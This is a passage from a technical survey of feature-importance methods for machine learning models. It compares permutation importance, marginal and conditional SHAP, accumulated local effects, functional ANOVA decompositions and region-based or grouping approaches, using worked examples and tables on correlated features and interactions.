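Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on artificial data with a known answer. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the last four had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were uniform between 0 and 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows and ranked the features by permutation importance.

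With no correlation, shuffling ranked the features by the size of their coefficients for all three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, it still did so for the linear regressions. But for the forests and networks, it ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is 1.2. Shuffling would have ranked the features correctly on the true function, so the error came from the fitted models. More training data reduced the error, and eliminated it when the correlation was weak.

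A simpler experiment shows how this happens in a forest. The target is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect on it. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, so the training rows lie close to a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ moves some rows into empty regions, such as the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. Each tree assigns that corner to a leaf that also contains training rows. If the nearby splits are on x₁, those are rows where both features are high. If the splits are on x₂, they are rows where both are low. The forest averages over its trees and predicts something in between, although the right prediction is high. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes the predictions, which makes x₂ appear important even though it has no effect on the target.

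Neural networks' errors are less systematic. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal. Permutation importance squares the errors, so these fluctuations raise the score whether they push predictions up or down.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature experiment and found inflated scores only for the forests. Their networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01, equal to the variance of the noise, so they had learned the linear formula almost perfectly and could extrapolate it. The forests' error was 0.12. Inflation therefore depends on what a model predicts where it has no data, not just on how flexible it is.

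### Accuracy on test data is no protection

Test rows usually come from the same distribution as the training rows, so a test score doesn't measure how the model behaves in regions without data. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) trained 100 networks on separate samples of 200 rows. Two strongly correlated features should have had importance scores of about 0.29 and 0.30. All the networks were accurate on data like their training data, and the scores based on squared SHAP values were about right on average, but for one network they were 0.69 and 0.005.

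With 10,000 rows the results were more stable but could still be wrong. In another example, x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9, and x₁ and x₂ should have had equal scores, with x₃ below them. A neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest each explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. The network's SHAP scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ were 1.31, 1.34 and 1.13, which is the right order. The forest's were 1.28, 1.05 and 1.37, which puts x₃ first.

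In the most extreme case, Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a fairly simple model, a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, to Boston house prices in thousands of dollars. The model explained 92% of the variance on test data. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448. The program computed this value by combining the house's features with those of other houses, and the model's predictions for some of these combinations were around −1,000, or minus a million dollars. The permutation importance of one zoning feature was about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices.

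Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest for the same data. A forest's prediction is an average of training outcomes, so even when it is wrong it stays within their range, while products of features can grow without limit.

### Credit for an unused feature

We can separate the second problem from the first using the earlier example f = x₁, which needs no extrapolation because we know the model everywhere. The model ignores x₂, and the two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. The prediction at the input (1, 1) is 1, and the average prediction is 0.

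Under marginal removal, knowing x₂ doesn't change the average prediction, so x₁ receives the whole attribution. Under conditional removal, knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the average prediction to 0.9, because x₁ is then likely to be close to 1. The conditional SHAP value of x₂ averages its contributions when it is added first and second, which gives ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45.

Permutation importance changes too. Ordinary shuffling gives x₁ a score of 2, twice its variance. If we instead draw the replacement from the distribution of x₁ given the row's x₂, the variance is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the score falls to twice that, 0.38.

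| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.38 | 0 |

The SHAP result holds beyond this input. Zhu and Apley derive the mean squared conditional SHAP values for this model, which are 1 − ¾ρ² for x₁ and ¼ρ² for x₂. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.39 and 0.20, and both approach ¼ as the correlation approaches 1.

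### Which kind of removal is right?

Critics of conditional removal object to the 0.45 because, if an explanation is supposed to describe f, a feature that f never uses should get zero. Zhu and Apley trace this objection to Sundararajan and Najmi and to a 2020 paper by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum.

This objection to conditional SHAP is fair, but it doesn't apply to every conditional method. In the table, conditional permutation gives x₂ a score of zero because it removes a feature only while all the others are known, so a feature the model doesn't use can't add anything. Conditional SHAP also considers the order in which x₂ comes first, when it substitutes for the missing x₁.

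Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use can even be useful. Suppose a lending model doesn't use age but does use years of employment, which is correlated with age. Marginal SHAP correctly gives age a value of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero value, which might alert an auditor to indirect discrimination. But a model that uses age directly could produce the same value, so the auditor would still have to check whether the model uses age.

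Frye and colleagues, among others, object to marginal removal because it queries the model at impossible inputs. This is harmful when f is a fitted model whose behaviour at those inputs is more or less accidental, but not in the example f = x₁, where the marginal results are exactly what we would want. A tester who wants to know how the model handles strange inputs could reasonably want an explanation that reflects them, since f really does predict minus a million dollars for some of them. But such an explanation doesn't help the owner of the house, because it consists largely of predictions for houses that don't exist.

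Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for explaining the model and conditional removal for learning about the data. That largely resolves the objection about unused features, since the model doesn't use x₂ but x₂ is informative in the data. It does less to resolve the objection about impossible inputs, because a SHAP value of 448 is true to the model but still doesn't help someone who wants to understand the model's predictions for real houses. Conditional SHAP isn't simply true to the data either, because it averages the predictions of a fitted model.

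The choice between model and data also leaves out a third aim, describing how the model uses each feature at inputs that really occur. Accumulated local effects and some newer decompositions, both described below, are meant to do this.

### Shuffling among similar rows

Conditional permutation importance goes back to a 2008 paper by Strobl and colleagues on random forests. For the walking-speed model, we would shuffle weights only among people of similar height, so that nobody ends up two metres tall and 48 kg. As Zhu and Apley describe the method, it works separately for each tree:

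1. Find the features that are strongly correlated with feature j.
2. Divide the rows into bins, using the values at which the tree splits on those features.
3. Shuffle feature j within each bin and measure the rise in the loss.

The bins can be narrow enough to prevent most extrapolation when there are only one or two correlated features. With many, each bin has to be wide to contain enough rows, so shuffling within it can again produce unrealistic rows.

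Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle without bins, building on a method by Fisher and colleagues. That method predicts feature j from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. This keeps most rows realistic, but some of the new values can fall outside the feature's range. Borgonovo and colleagues use ranks to convert every feature to a normal distribution, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back, so the new values always stay within the observed range.

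They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they would be jointly normal after rescaling each one separately. If the model is also a perfect predictor and the loss is squared error, the score is twice the total index computed with conditional removal. In the housing regression, the zoning feature's score fell from about 220 to 0.72. A second version uses knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the joint distribution of the real ones. It has a similar guarantee but gave the zoning feature a score of 54. The large gap suggests that the housing data or the model doesn't meet the assumptions, so the guarantee is a weak reason to trust either number.

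Restricting the shuffling also lowers the scores of features that the model relies on. Take x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₃ is independent of both:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

The conditional score ranks x₃ first, although its coefficient is only half as large. Hooker and Mentch call this compensation, because x₂ supplies most of the information in x₁. They accept it to avoid extrapolation. Zhu and Apley consider it just as serious as extrapolation, especially if the correlation might not last. For example, a factory that has always raised temperature and pressure together might start to control them separately. The coefficients would then matter more than the old correlation.

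Each side can therefore call the other's scores wrong. In the ten-feature experiment, Hooker and Mentch compare the scores with the coefficients, by which x₁ is as important as x₃. Borgonovo and colleagues compare them with the conditional score of the true function, which is 0.033 for x₁ and about 0.17 for x₃. A score of 0.17 for x₁ is correct judged by the coefficients, but about five times too high judged by the conditional score.

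### Refitting without the feature

Deleting the feature, retraining the model and measuring the drop in accuracy also avoids extrapolation. For f = x₁ with ρ = 0.9, the best model without x₁ predicts 0.9x₂, and its squared error is 0.19 higher. That is half the conditional permutation score of 0.38, and Hooker and Mentch prove that this ratio holds approximately for linear models in general. In their simulations, retraining and conditional permutation ranked the features in the same order.

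They also compared a random forest's default permutation score with a refitting method on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in the fitted forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. An analyst selecting features by the default score might have kept temperature and dropped the year. They suggest this could have harmed later analysis.

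Refitting takes one training run per feature, so 50 features need 50 new models, none of which is the model we wanted to explain.

Both approaches can miss an important pair of features. If the target is x₁ + x₂ with ρ = 0.9, deleting either feature raises the error by only 0.19, but deleting both raises it by 3.8. Someone who deleted every feature with a low score would therefore lose nearly all the predictive power. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together and refitting, a check that no set of single-feature scores can replace. The drawback is that there are many combinations to check.

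### Is the extra work necessary?

Conditional permutation takes much more computation than ordinary shuffling. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, note that it works for datasets of up to about 500 rows but becomes impractical as samples grow. They propose a test for random forests that shows whether shuffling a feature moves rows away from the training data.

The test uses the fact that a tree's prediction for a row depends only on the training rows in the same leaf. If these rows are far from the row itself, the tree is extrapolating. The test has four steps:

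1. Before training, add a column of random numbers, which is certain to be independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle a real feature and compute each row's average distance to the training rows in its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
4. Test whether the first set of distances differs from the second by more than chance would explain.

In a simulation, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of at most 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but each nearly determines the other, so an analyst who checked only correlations would have missed the dependence.

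The test fails when there are many features, because the distances between rows all become similar. For a prostate cancer dataset with 12,600 genes, Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 most variable genes, combined them into seven summary features and tested those.

Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as correct and any excess over it as distortion from extrapolation. But for f = x₁, the permutation score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.38, even though the model is right everywhere. A low p-value means that shuffling produces unusual rows. It doesn't show that the model predicts badly on those rows or that the conditional score is the one the analyst needs.

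### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence has the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance. A conditional plot avoids this by averaging predictions only over rows that have a given value of the feature. However, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, explains that it mixes the effects of correlated features. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, so a conditional plot for height includes some of the effect of weight. Regression has the same problem when an analyst leaves out a relevant variable.

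Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects plot. It uses small changes, which keep each row close to where it was:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For every row, run the model with the feature at the top of the row's interval and again at the bottom, leaving the other features alone. The difference is the row's local effect.
3. Average the local effects within each interval.
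4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

For someone who is 175 cm tall and weighs 72 kg, the method might compare predictions at 170 and 180 cm, keeping the weight at 72 kg. Both combinations are realistic. Taking the difference between the predictions also cancels weight's influence on their level, which distorts the conditional plot. The method needs two model calls per row, regardless of the number of intervals. With 10,000 rows, it needs 20,000 calls, while a partial dependence plot with 20 grid values needs 200,000.

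For the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, we already have two of the three curves from the section on SHAP: the partial dependence is x₁, and the conditional plot is (1 + ρ)x₁ + 2ρx₁². For the accumulated local effects, we need the average slope among rows with a given x₁, which is 1 + 2ρx₁. Adding up this slope from left to right gives x₁ + ρx₁², and centring it gives x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1). The table shows how far each curve rises or falls from its value at x₁ = 0 when ρ = 0.9:

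| x₁ | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects | Conditional plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 11 |

The last two columns differ by ρx₁ + ρx₁². This is the part of the change that comes from x₂ moving along with x₁, and accumulated local effects leave it out.

The partial dependence and accumulated local effects curves slope in opposite directions at x₁ = −2. Partial dependence averages over all values of x₂, which gives a slope of 1. But rows with x₁ near −2 mostly have x₂ near −1.8, where the slope is about −2.6. For those rows, lowering x₁ raises the prediction, and only the accumulated local effects curve shows this.

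For any fixed x₂, however, this model is a straight line in x₁, so no single row's prediction follows the curve. The left end of the curve describes rows with low x₂, and the right end rows with high x₂. The curve shows how the model responds near each value of x₁, but not how one row's prediction would change if its x₁ went from −2 to 2.

This difficulty disappears if the model is additive in a feature, because the accumulated curve then equals the feature's own term, up to an additive constant, however the features are correlated. For example, if f = x₁ and does not depend on x₂, the curve for x₁ is a line with slope 1 and the curve for x₂ is flat.

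### Importance scores from local effects

Zhu and Apley turn these curves into importance scores. The variance of a feature's accumulated curve measures its main effect. To include interactions, they link one local effect from each interval into a path, rather than averaging the local effects within each interval. This gives a bundle of curves, and the variance over the bundle is the total score. They prove that the total score is never below the main-effect score, and that the two are equal only if the model is additive in the feature. In that case, both equal the variance of the feature's own term.

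There are several ways to link the local effects. The simplest joins the smallest effects in all the intervals, then the second smallest, and so on. For the running example, this gives a main-effect score of 1 + 2ρ² and a total score of 5 − 2ρ². We can compare them with the other scores for x₁, assuming that the fitted and refitted models are both as good as possible:

| Score of x₁ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
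|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 10 | 16.5 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 10 | 1.9 |
| Rise in squared error after refitting without x₁ | 5 | 0.95 |
| Accumulated local effects, main effect | 1 | 2.6 |
| Accumulated local effects, total | 5 | 3.4 |

The scores from local effects change much less than the others, but still change because the model has an interaction. At ρ = 0.9, x₂ hardly varies among rows with the same x₁, so most of the interaction is included in the main effect.

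In the experiment with three equally accurate models, the total scores ranked the features correctly for all three. The simplest linking method was less reliable for tree models, because their predictions change abruptly and the method sorts these jumps into paths as if they were interactions. It gave an irrelevant feature in the forest a score of 0.21. Linking rows with similar values of the other features reduced this to 0.04. This version took two to three seconds per feature on a laptop, compared with up to a minute for 50 shuffles and 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP.

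Not every score built on local effects works. Borgonovo and colleagues tried one that averages the squared change in the model's output across each interval. The changes shrink as the intervals get narrower, so the score depends on the grid. In the ten-feature experiment, it was far from their reference values. Another of their scores, which uses squared slopes, gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅. This matches the coefficients but not their conditional reference values.

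### Decompositions for correlated features

The functional decomposition used so far comes from marginal removal, so it also evaluates the model at unrealistic inputs. An older alternative is the generalized functional ANOVA, which Stone introduced in 1994 and Hooker developed in 2007. It also writes the model as a sum of main effects and interactions, but it requires each part to average zero given any smaller group of its own features. An interaction of x₁ and x₂ then contains nothing that a function of x₁ or of x₂ alone could capture.

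For the running example, this rule gives x₁ the main effect

x₁ + [2ρ / (1 + ρ²)] × (x₁² − 1),

and x₂ the same with x₂ in place of x₁. When ρ = 0, this is the familiar x₁. At ρ = 0.9, the factor in brackets is 0.99, and the interaction that remains has a variance of only 0.08, out of 11.04 for the predictions. When x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, 2x₁x₂ is almost the same as x₁² + x₂², which needs no interaction. On the data that really occur, the model is therefore nearly additive, although its formula contains a strong interaction.

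The rule also gives the unused feature no credit. For f = x₁, the main effect of x₁ is x₁ and every part that involves x₂ is zero. If we divide each part equally among its features, as SHAP does, the shares at (1, 1) are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This is the result that critics of conditional removal want, and the definition that produces it depends only on the model's predictions where there are data.

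Until recently, analysts rarely used this decomposition because it was very hard to compute. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) shows how to estimate it for models made of trees. The algorithm extends each tree's splits into a complete grid and requires the parts to average zero within each cell of that grid, instead of at every value. This gives a least-squares problem whose running time is proportional to the number of rows. Bénard proves that this version is unique and that the estimates converge to it. Within each tree, the interactions are exactly uncorrelated with the main effects of the same features. For the whole model this is only approximately true, and the approximation is good if the density of the data doesn't vary much within a cell. In experiments, TreeSHAP's results were closely related to this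 decomposition, but they were noisier and sometimes mixed main effects with interactions.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for categorical features with any pattern of dependence. It writes the model as a weighted sum of simple functions, each divided by the probability of the categories it involves, and finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations. An ordinary computer can solve the full system for up to about 10,000 combinations of categories.

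The solution is unique only if every combination of feature values has positive probability. Otherwise several decompositions fit the model equally well, and the analyst has to choose among them. This happens when two features are always equal, as with the duplicated height column at the start.

A second paper by the same group, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to continuous features. It assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that the data density stays above some minimum throughout the box. Strong correlation makes the second assumption less realistic because it leaves the corners of the box almost empty. The paper proves that the decomposition exists and has an explicit form, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for a given number of rows.

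The experiments are encouraging. On six real datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced more than 80% of the variance of each model's predictions. In an artificial test, the estimate correctly gave an unused feature almost no effect, but so did the SHAP methods in the comparison. The distribution in that test can't produce a correlation above one third, so the test provides little evidence about strongly correlated features, where the methods disagree most.

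## Can the methods be brought into agreement?

Interactions and correlated features cause most of the disagreements, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce the effects of both. We can divide the inputs into regions and explain the model separately in each, explain groups of features instead of single features, or train the model so that its explanations agree.

### A model that needs one split

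Laberge and colleagues illustrate the first idea with a model that returns x₀ if x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. It has five independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and ignores the last two. We can work out the global scores of the others exactly:

| Score | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the partial dependence plot | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
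| Permutation importance, averaging predictions first | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The methods disagree most about x₁, which only decides which of the other two features the model returns. Its effect consists entirely of interactions.

Suppose we explain only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0, and draw the replacement values from that region too. The model is then x₀, and all three methods give x₀ a score of 0.33 and every other feature zero. In the other region, x₂ gets 0.33. When Laberge and colleagues searched for the best split in sampled data, they found it at x₁ = 0.02, very close to the true boundary at 0.

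x₁ now scores zero in both regions, although it still determines which feature matters. That information is now in the description of the regions, so the regional scores are misleading without that description.

### How an FD-Tree finds the regions

For a real model, we don't know in advance where to split. Laberge and colleagues search with an FD-Tree (functional decomposition tree), a decision tree whose leaves are the regions. It starts by swapping values between rows. Here are the predictions of the running example, f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, for three rows when x₁ comes from one row and x₂ from another:

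| | x₂ = 1 (row 1) | x₂ = −1 (row 2) | x₂ = 0 (row 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 (row 1) | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0 (row 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = −1 (row 3) | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | −1 | 0 | |

The predictions for the real rows are on the diagonal and average 0.67. The averages on the right are the partial dependence on x₁, so the pure effect of x₁ in row 1 is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The averages at the bottom are what remains of each prediction when we remove x₁, so its full effect in row 1 is 4 − 1 = 3. The interaction is the difference between the full and pure effects, 3 − 0.33 = 2.67.

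To explain a region, we only need the part of the table that belongs to its rows. The program can therefore test thousands of splits without running the model again:

1. Draw a sample of rows (600 in the experiments) and compute such a table for every feature.
2. For each possible split, compute the average squared gap between pure and full effects on both sides, and add the two results.
3. Make the split with the smallest total.
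4. Repeat within each part until the tree reaches the chosen depth.

With 600 rows and ten features, the tables take 3.6 million model calls. The search greedily takes the best split at each step, without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits later. To save time, it tries only the features that interact most.

The program can also minimise the variance that the main effects don't capture, but this measure can miss useful splits. Suppose a model returns x₀ multiplied by the signs of x₁ and x₂. Splitting on x₁ turns the three-way interaction into a two-way interaction with the same variance, so the uncaptured variance doesn't change. But the gap between pure and full effects falls by a third, because it counts an interaction once for each feature involved.

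FD-Trees build on two earlier methods. REPID searches for regions where the individual curves of one feature are nearly parallel, so it needs a separate tree for each feature. GADGET covers all features with one tree and extends the idea to SHAP and accumulated local effects. Its SHAP version is slow because it recomputes the SHAP values after every split. Laberge and colleagues prove that GADGET's objective for partial dependence also measures interactions, so its regions can also bring SHAP and permutation importance into closer agreement.

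### Results on six datasets

Laberge and colleagues trained 60 random forests and boosted tree models on six datasets and fitted nine FD-Trees to each model. They had to compare the results carefully because even random splits reduce disagreement between explanations. Predictions vary less within a small region, so every explanation shrinks, and so do the differences between them.

They therefore also tried an ordinary decision tree fitted to the model's predictions, which directly minimises that variation. This tree gave the smallest explanations, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement more. This is good evidence that FD-Trees find regions with weaker interactions.

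Three objectives, including GADGET's, performed similarly, but they differed significantly in seven of twelve comparisons. In all seven, the objective based on the gap between pure and full effects gave the least disagreement.

Some of the regions are easy to interpret. For random forests that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the first split always separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the prediction for married people but raised it for unmarried people. For California house prices, two levels of splits on latitude and longitude divided the state into four areas, each containing one of Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose.

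Other models were harder to simplify. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, the methods still disagreed in some of the eight regions about how important one angle was. For a bank's marketing data, partial dependence remained a poor guide to the SHAP values in two of the regions. Laberge and colleagues suggest it may be safer not to explain the model there.

The regions can also change with the sample. The first split was very stable for the income and bicycle data, but on the other datasets it needed more rows to become stable.

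### Regions for correlated features

GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, applies the same idea to correlation. It can search for regions where pure and full effects agree, or where marginal and conditional removal agree. The paper illustrates both with the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ is standard normal, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ is normally distributed around x₃.

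| Inputs | x₁, pure effect | x₁, full effect | x₄, marginal removal | x₄, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 3x₁x₂ | 2x₄ | 2x₄ + average of x₃ given x₄ |
| Only x₂ = 1 | 3x₁ | 3x₁ | 2x₄ | 2x₄ + average of x₃ given x₄ |
| Only x₃ = 1 | 0 | 3x₁x₂ | 2(x₄ − 1) | 2(x₄ − 1) |

Splitting on x₂ removes the disagreement about x₁, because x₂ is constant in each region and so cannot interact with x₁. Splitting on x₃ removes the disagreement about x₄, because x₄ no longer carries any information about x₃. Removing both disagreements requires both splits, and therefore four regions.

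GRANITE uses the same tables of swapped predictions. For conditional removal, it averages only over rows whose kept features are similar to those of the explained row. It also adds a small penalty for each extra region and undoes splits that don't reduce disagreement enough to offset the penalty.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals with a boosted tree model, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on test data. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, with the range across the three models:

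| Methods compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves and partial dependence | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and the loss reduction from one feature alone | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional plots and partial dependence | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

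The first two rows concern interactions and the last two concern correlation. Herbinger and colleagues minimised each disagreement separately, so these results don't show how many regions it would take to remove all the disagreements at once.

Agreement between methods within regions can hide a feature's global importance, as the working-day feature shows. Ordinary permutation importance ranked it second, but conditional permutation importance gave it zero, because the day of the week and the holiday column together determine whether a day is a working day. Both results are informative, since the model uses the feature but could have done without it. After GRANITE split the data on this feature, both methods gave it zero in every region. Herbinger and colleagues stress that it still matters globally, because the model behaves very differently on working and non-working days.

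### Smooth interactions need many regions

Regions work best when a model's behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. In the running example, the slope for x₂ is 1 + 2x₁, which changes gradually, so there is no natural place to split.

If we split anyway and the features are independent, the interaction's variance within a region is 4 times the variance of x₁ in that region. Cutting x₁ into two, four and eight pieces at the best points therefore leaves about 36%, 12% and 3.5% of the disagreement. These figures are close to the first row of the bicycle results, although this model has no distinct regions. So a large fall in disagreement is weak evidence that the regions correspond to anything real in the model.

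The explanations can also be badly wrong near a boundary. With two regions, rows with x₁ = 0.1 and x₁ = −0.1 have almost the same true slope for x₂, 1.2 and 0.8, but their regional partial dependence plots have slopes of 2.6 and −0.6. Laberge and colleagues likewise warn that jumps between regional plots aren't jumps in the model.

Extra regions reduce these errors but add more plots to read. For the robot arm, eight features in eight regions require 64 plots. Herbinger and colleagues suggest including pairwise interactions in the explanation and using regions only to remove interactions among three or more features. The running example would then need no split. The robot arm needed four regions instead of eight. The interaction between two of the joints had opposite signs in two of those regions, and strong disagreement remained for the same pair in the other two.

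### Explaining groups of features

Grouping the features that interact, as Xu and colleagues do, also removes the need to divide an interaction among them. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove that interactions between groups cause explanation methods to disagree. They prove the same for faithfulness metrics, which score how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Without such interactions, one explanation is best on every metric.

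To see why metrics disagree, consider the running example at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The prediction is 4 with both features, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Different tests favour different explanations:

| Test | Best number for x₁ | Best number for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one feature from the input | 3 | 3 |
| Require a sum of 4 and equal treatment | 2 | 2 |

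No pair of numbers can pass all three tests. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as one group, its contribution is 4 in every test. When a benchmark ranks explanation methods by one such test, we may therefore learn more about how the test treats interactions than about the methods.

According to a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes, the grouping algorithm, called AGREED, starts with single features or small patches of an image. It finds the group with the largest gap between its pure and full effects, merges that group with the one it interacts with most, and repeats. In images, it merges only neighbouring patches and finds new groups for each image.

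According to the summary, AGREED recovered the correct groups in artificial tables. On the bank's marketing data, merging groups made the explanation methods agree more closely and moved the measures of unfaithfulness towards zero. On photographs, with three image networks, AGREED produced less disagreement than fixed grids or an ordinary segmentation method with patches of the same average size.

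Grouping suits features like latitude and longitude, which people already think of together. It works poorly for the model that switches between x₀ and x₂. All three features would end up in one group, whose contribution is just the prediction minus its average. The methods would agree perfectly without explaining anything, whereas one split describes the model completely. We also need another plot to show how the features inside a group work together. Laberge and Ahmad end a presentation of the method by asking how to interpret a group's contribution.

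### Training a model whose explanations agree

We can also change the model rather than the explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty to a neural network's training loss when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. It compares the plain gradient with integrated gradients, because both are differentiable, and measures agreement by the correlations between the two methods' scores and between their rankings.

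On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods that weren't used in the training. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, it rose from 56% to 79%.

The cost in accuracy depended on the dataset. The table shows test accuracy in percent, where the weight is the share of the loss that the penalty makes up:

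| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because these networks still beat a linear model. But on the housing data, a weight of 0.5 halved the network's advantage over the linear model. When the penalty used only the correlation between scores, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model.

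To check whether the explanations had become meaningless, they also added random columns to the data and counted how often one appeared among the top five features. Overall, they found no systematic increase, but for SHAP on the housing data, the share of explanations with a random column in the top five rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

The penalty made the networks closer to linear. Keeping the networks' weights small did too, but it hardly improved agreement. One likely reason is that the plain gradient and integrated gradients can disagree even for a linear model. If two features have coefficients of 3 and 1 and are 1 and 5 units from the baseline, the gradient ranks the first feature higher (3 against 1), but integrated gradients ranks the second higher (5 against 3). The penalty therefore also applies to differences that interactions do not cause.

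The explanations describe the new network trained with the penalty, so no one can use them to explain a decision the old network has already made. For a model that isn't yet in use, giving up a little accuracy for simpler behaviour may be worthwhile, but then an additive model is an obvious alternative, because its partial dependence and SHAP agree without a penalty.

### Does agreement make an explanation trustworthy?

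Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance can disagree and all be correct. In the model x₃ + 1.5x₁x₂ from an earlier section, they ranked the features differently because they measure different things, and each ranking was correct for what it measured. Laberge and colleagues argue that the methods are trustworthy only when they agree, which is too strict.

Agreement isn't sufficient either, especially if we only compare rankings. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with independent standard normal features, the scores of x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 1 for partial dependence, 5 and 2 for mean squared SHAP values, and 8 and 5 for total effect variance. x₁ ranks first under every method, but the interaction accounts for 44% of the variance, which no ranking would reveal.

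Even when the methods agree exactly, the result may depend on how the model behaves where there are no data. In an earlier example, two features are always equal, and one model returns the first feature while another returns the average of the two. Neither model has an interaction, so all the marginal methods agree about each one. But they give the second feature no credit in the first model and half the credit in the second model.

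The marginal methods all run the models on inputs where the two features differ, so comparing these methods with each other can't show how much their results depend on those inputs. Conditional SHAP would split the credit equally between the two features in both models. *EXAGREE* (2024) treats differences between equally accurate models as part of the disagreement problem, and those differences remain even if the methods are made to agree about one model.

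Disagreement between the methods can also be useful. Laberge and colleagues cite work that uses it to detect irregularities in models and data. For analysts who don't want to use regions, they recommend showing the global scores from partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side, since large gaps between the scores indicate which features interact.

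## How far can the explanations be trusted as accounts of the model?

Even when the methods agree, a user can draw the wrong conclusion from them. A loan applicant who sees a positive SHAP value for her income may infer that earning more would raise her score. A data scientist may drop a feature because its SHAP values are small, assuming that the model barely relies on it. SHAP values alone don't justify either conclusion about the model's behavior.

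### Different models with the same SHAP value

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity here means that in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. Marginal SHAP and expected gradients have both properties.

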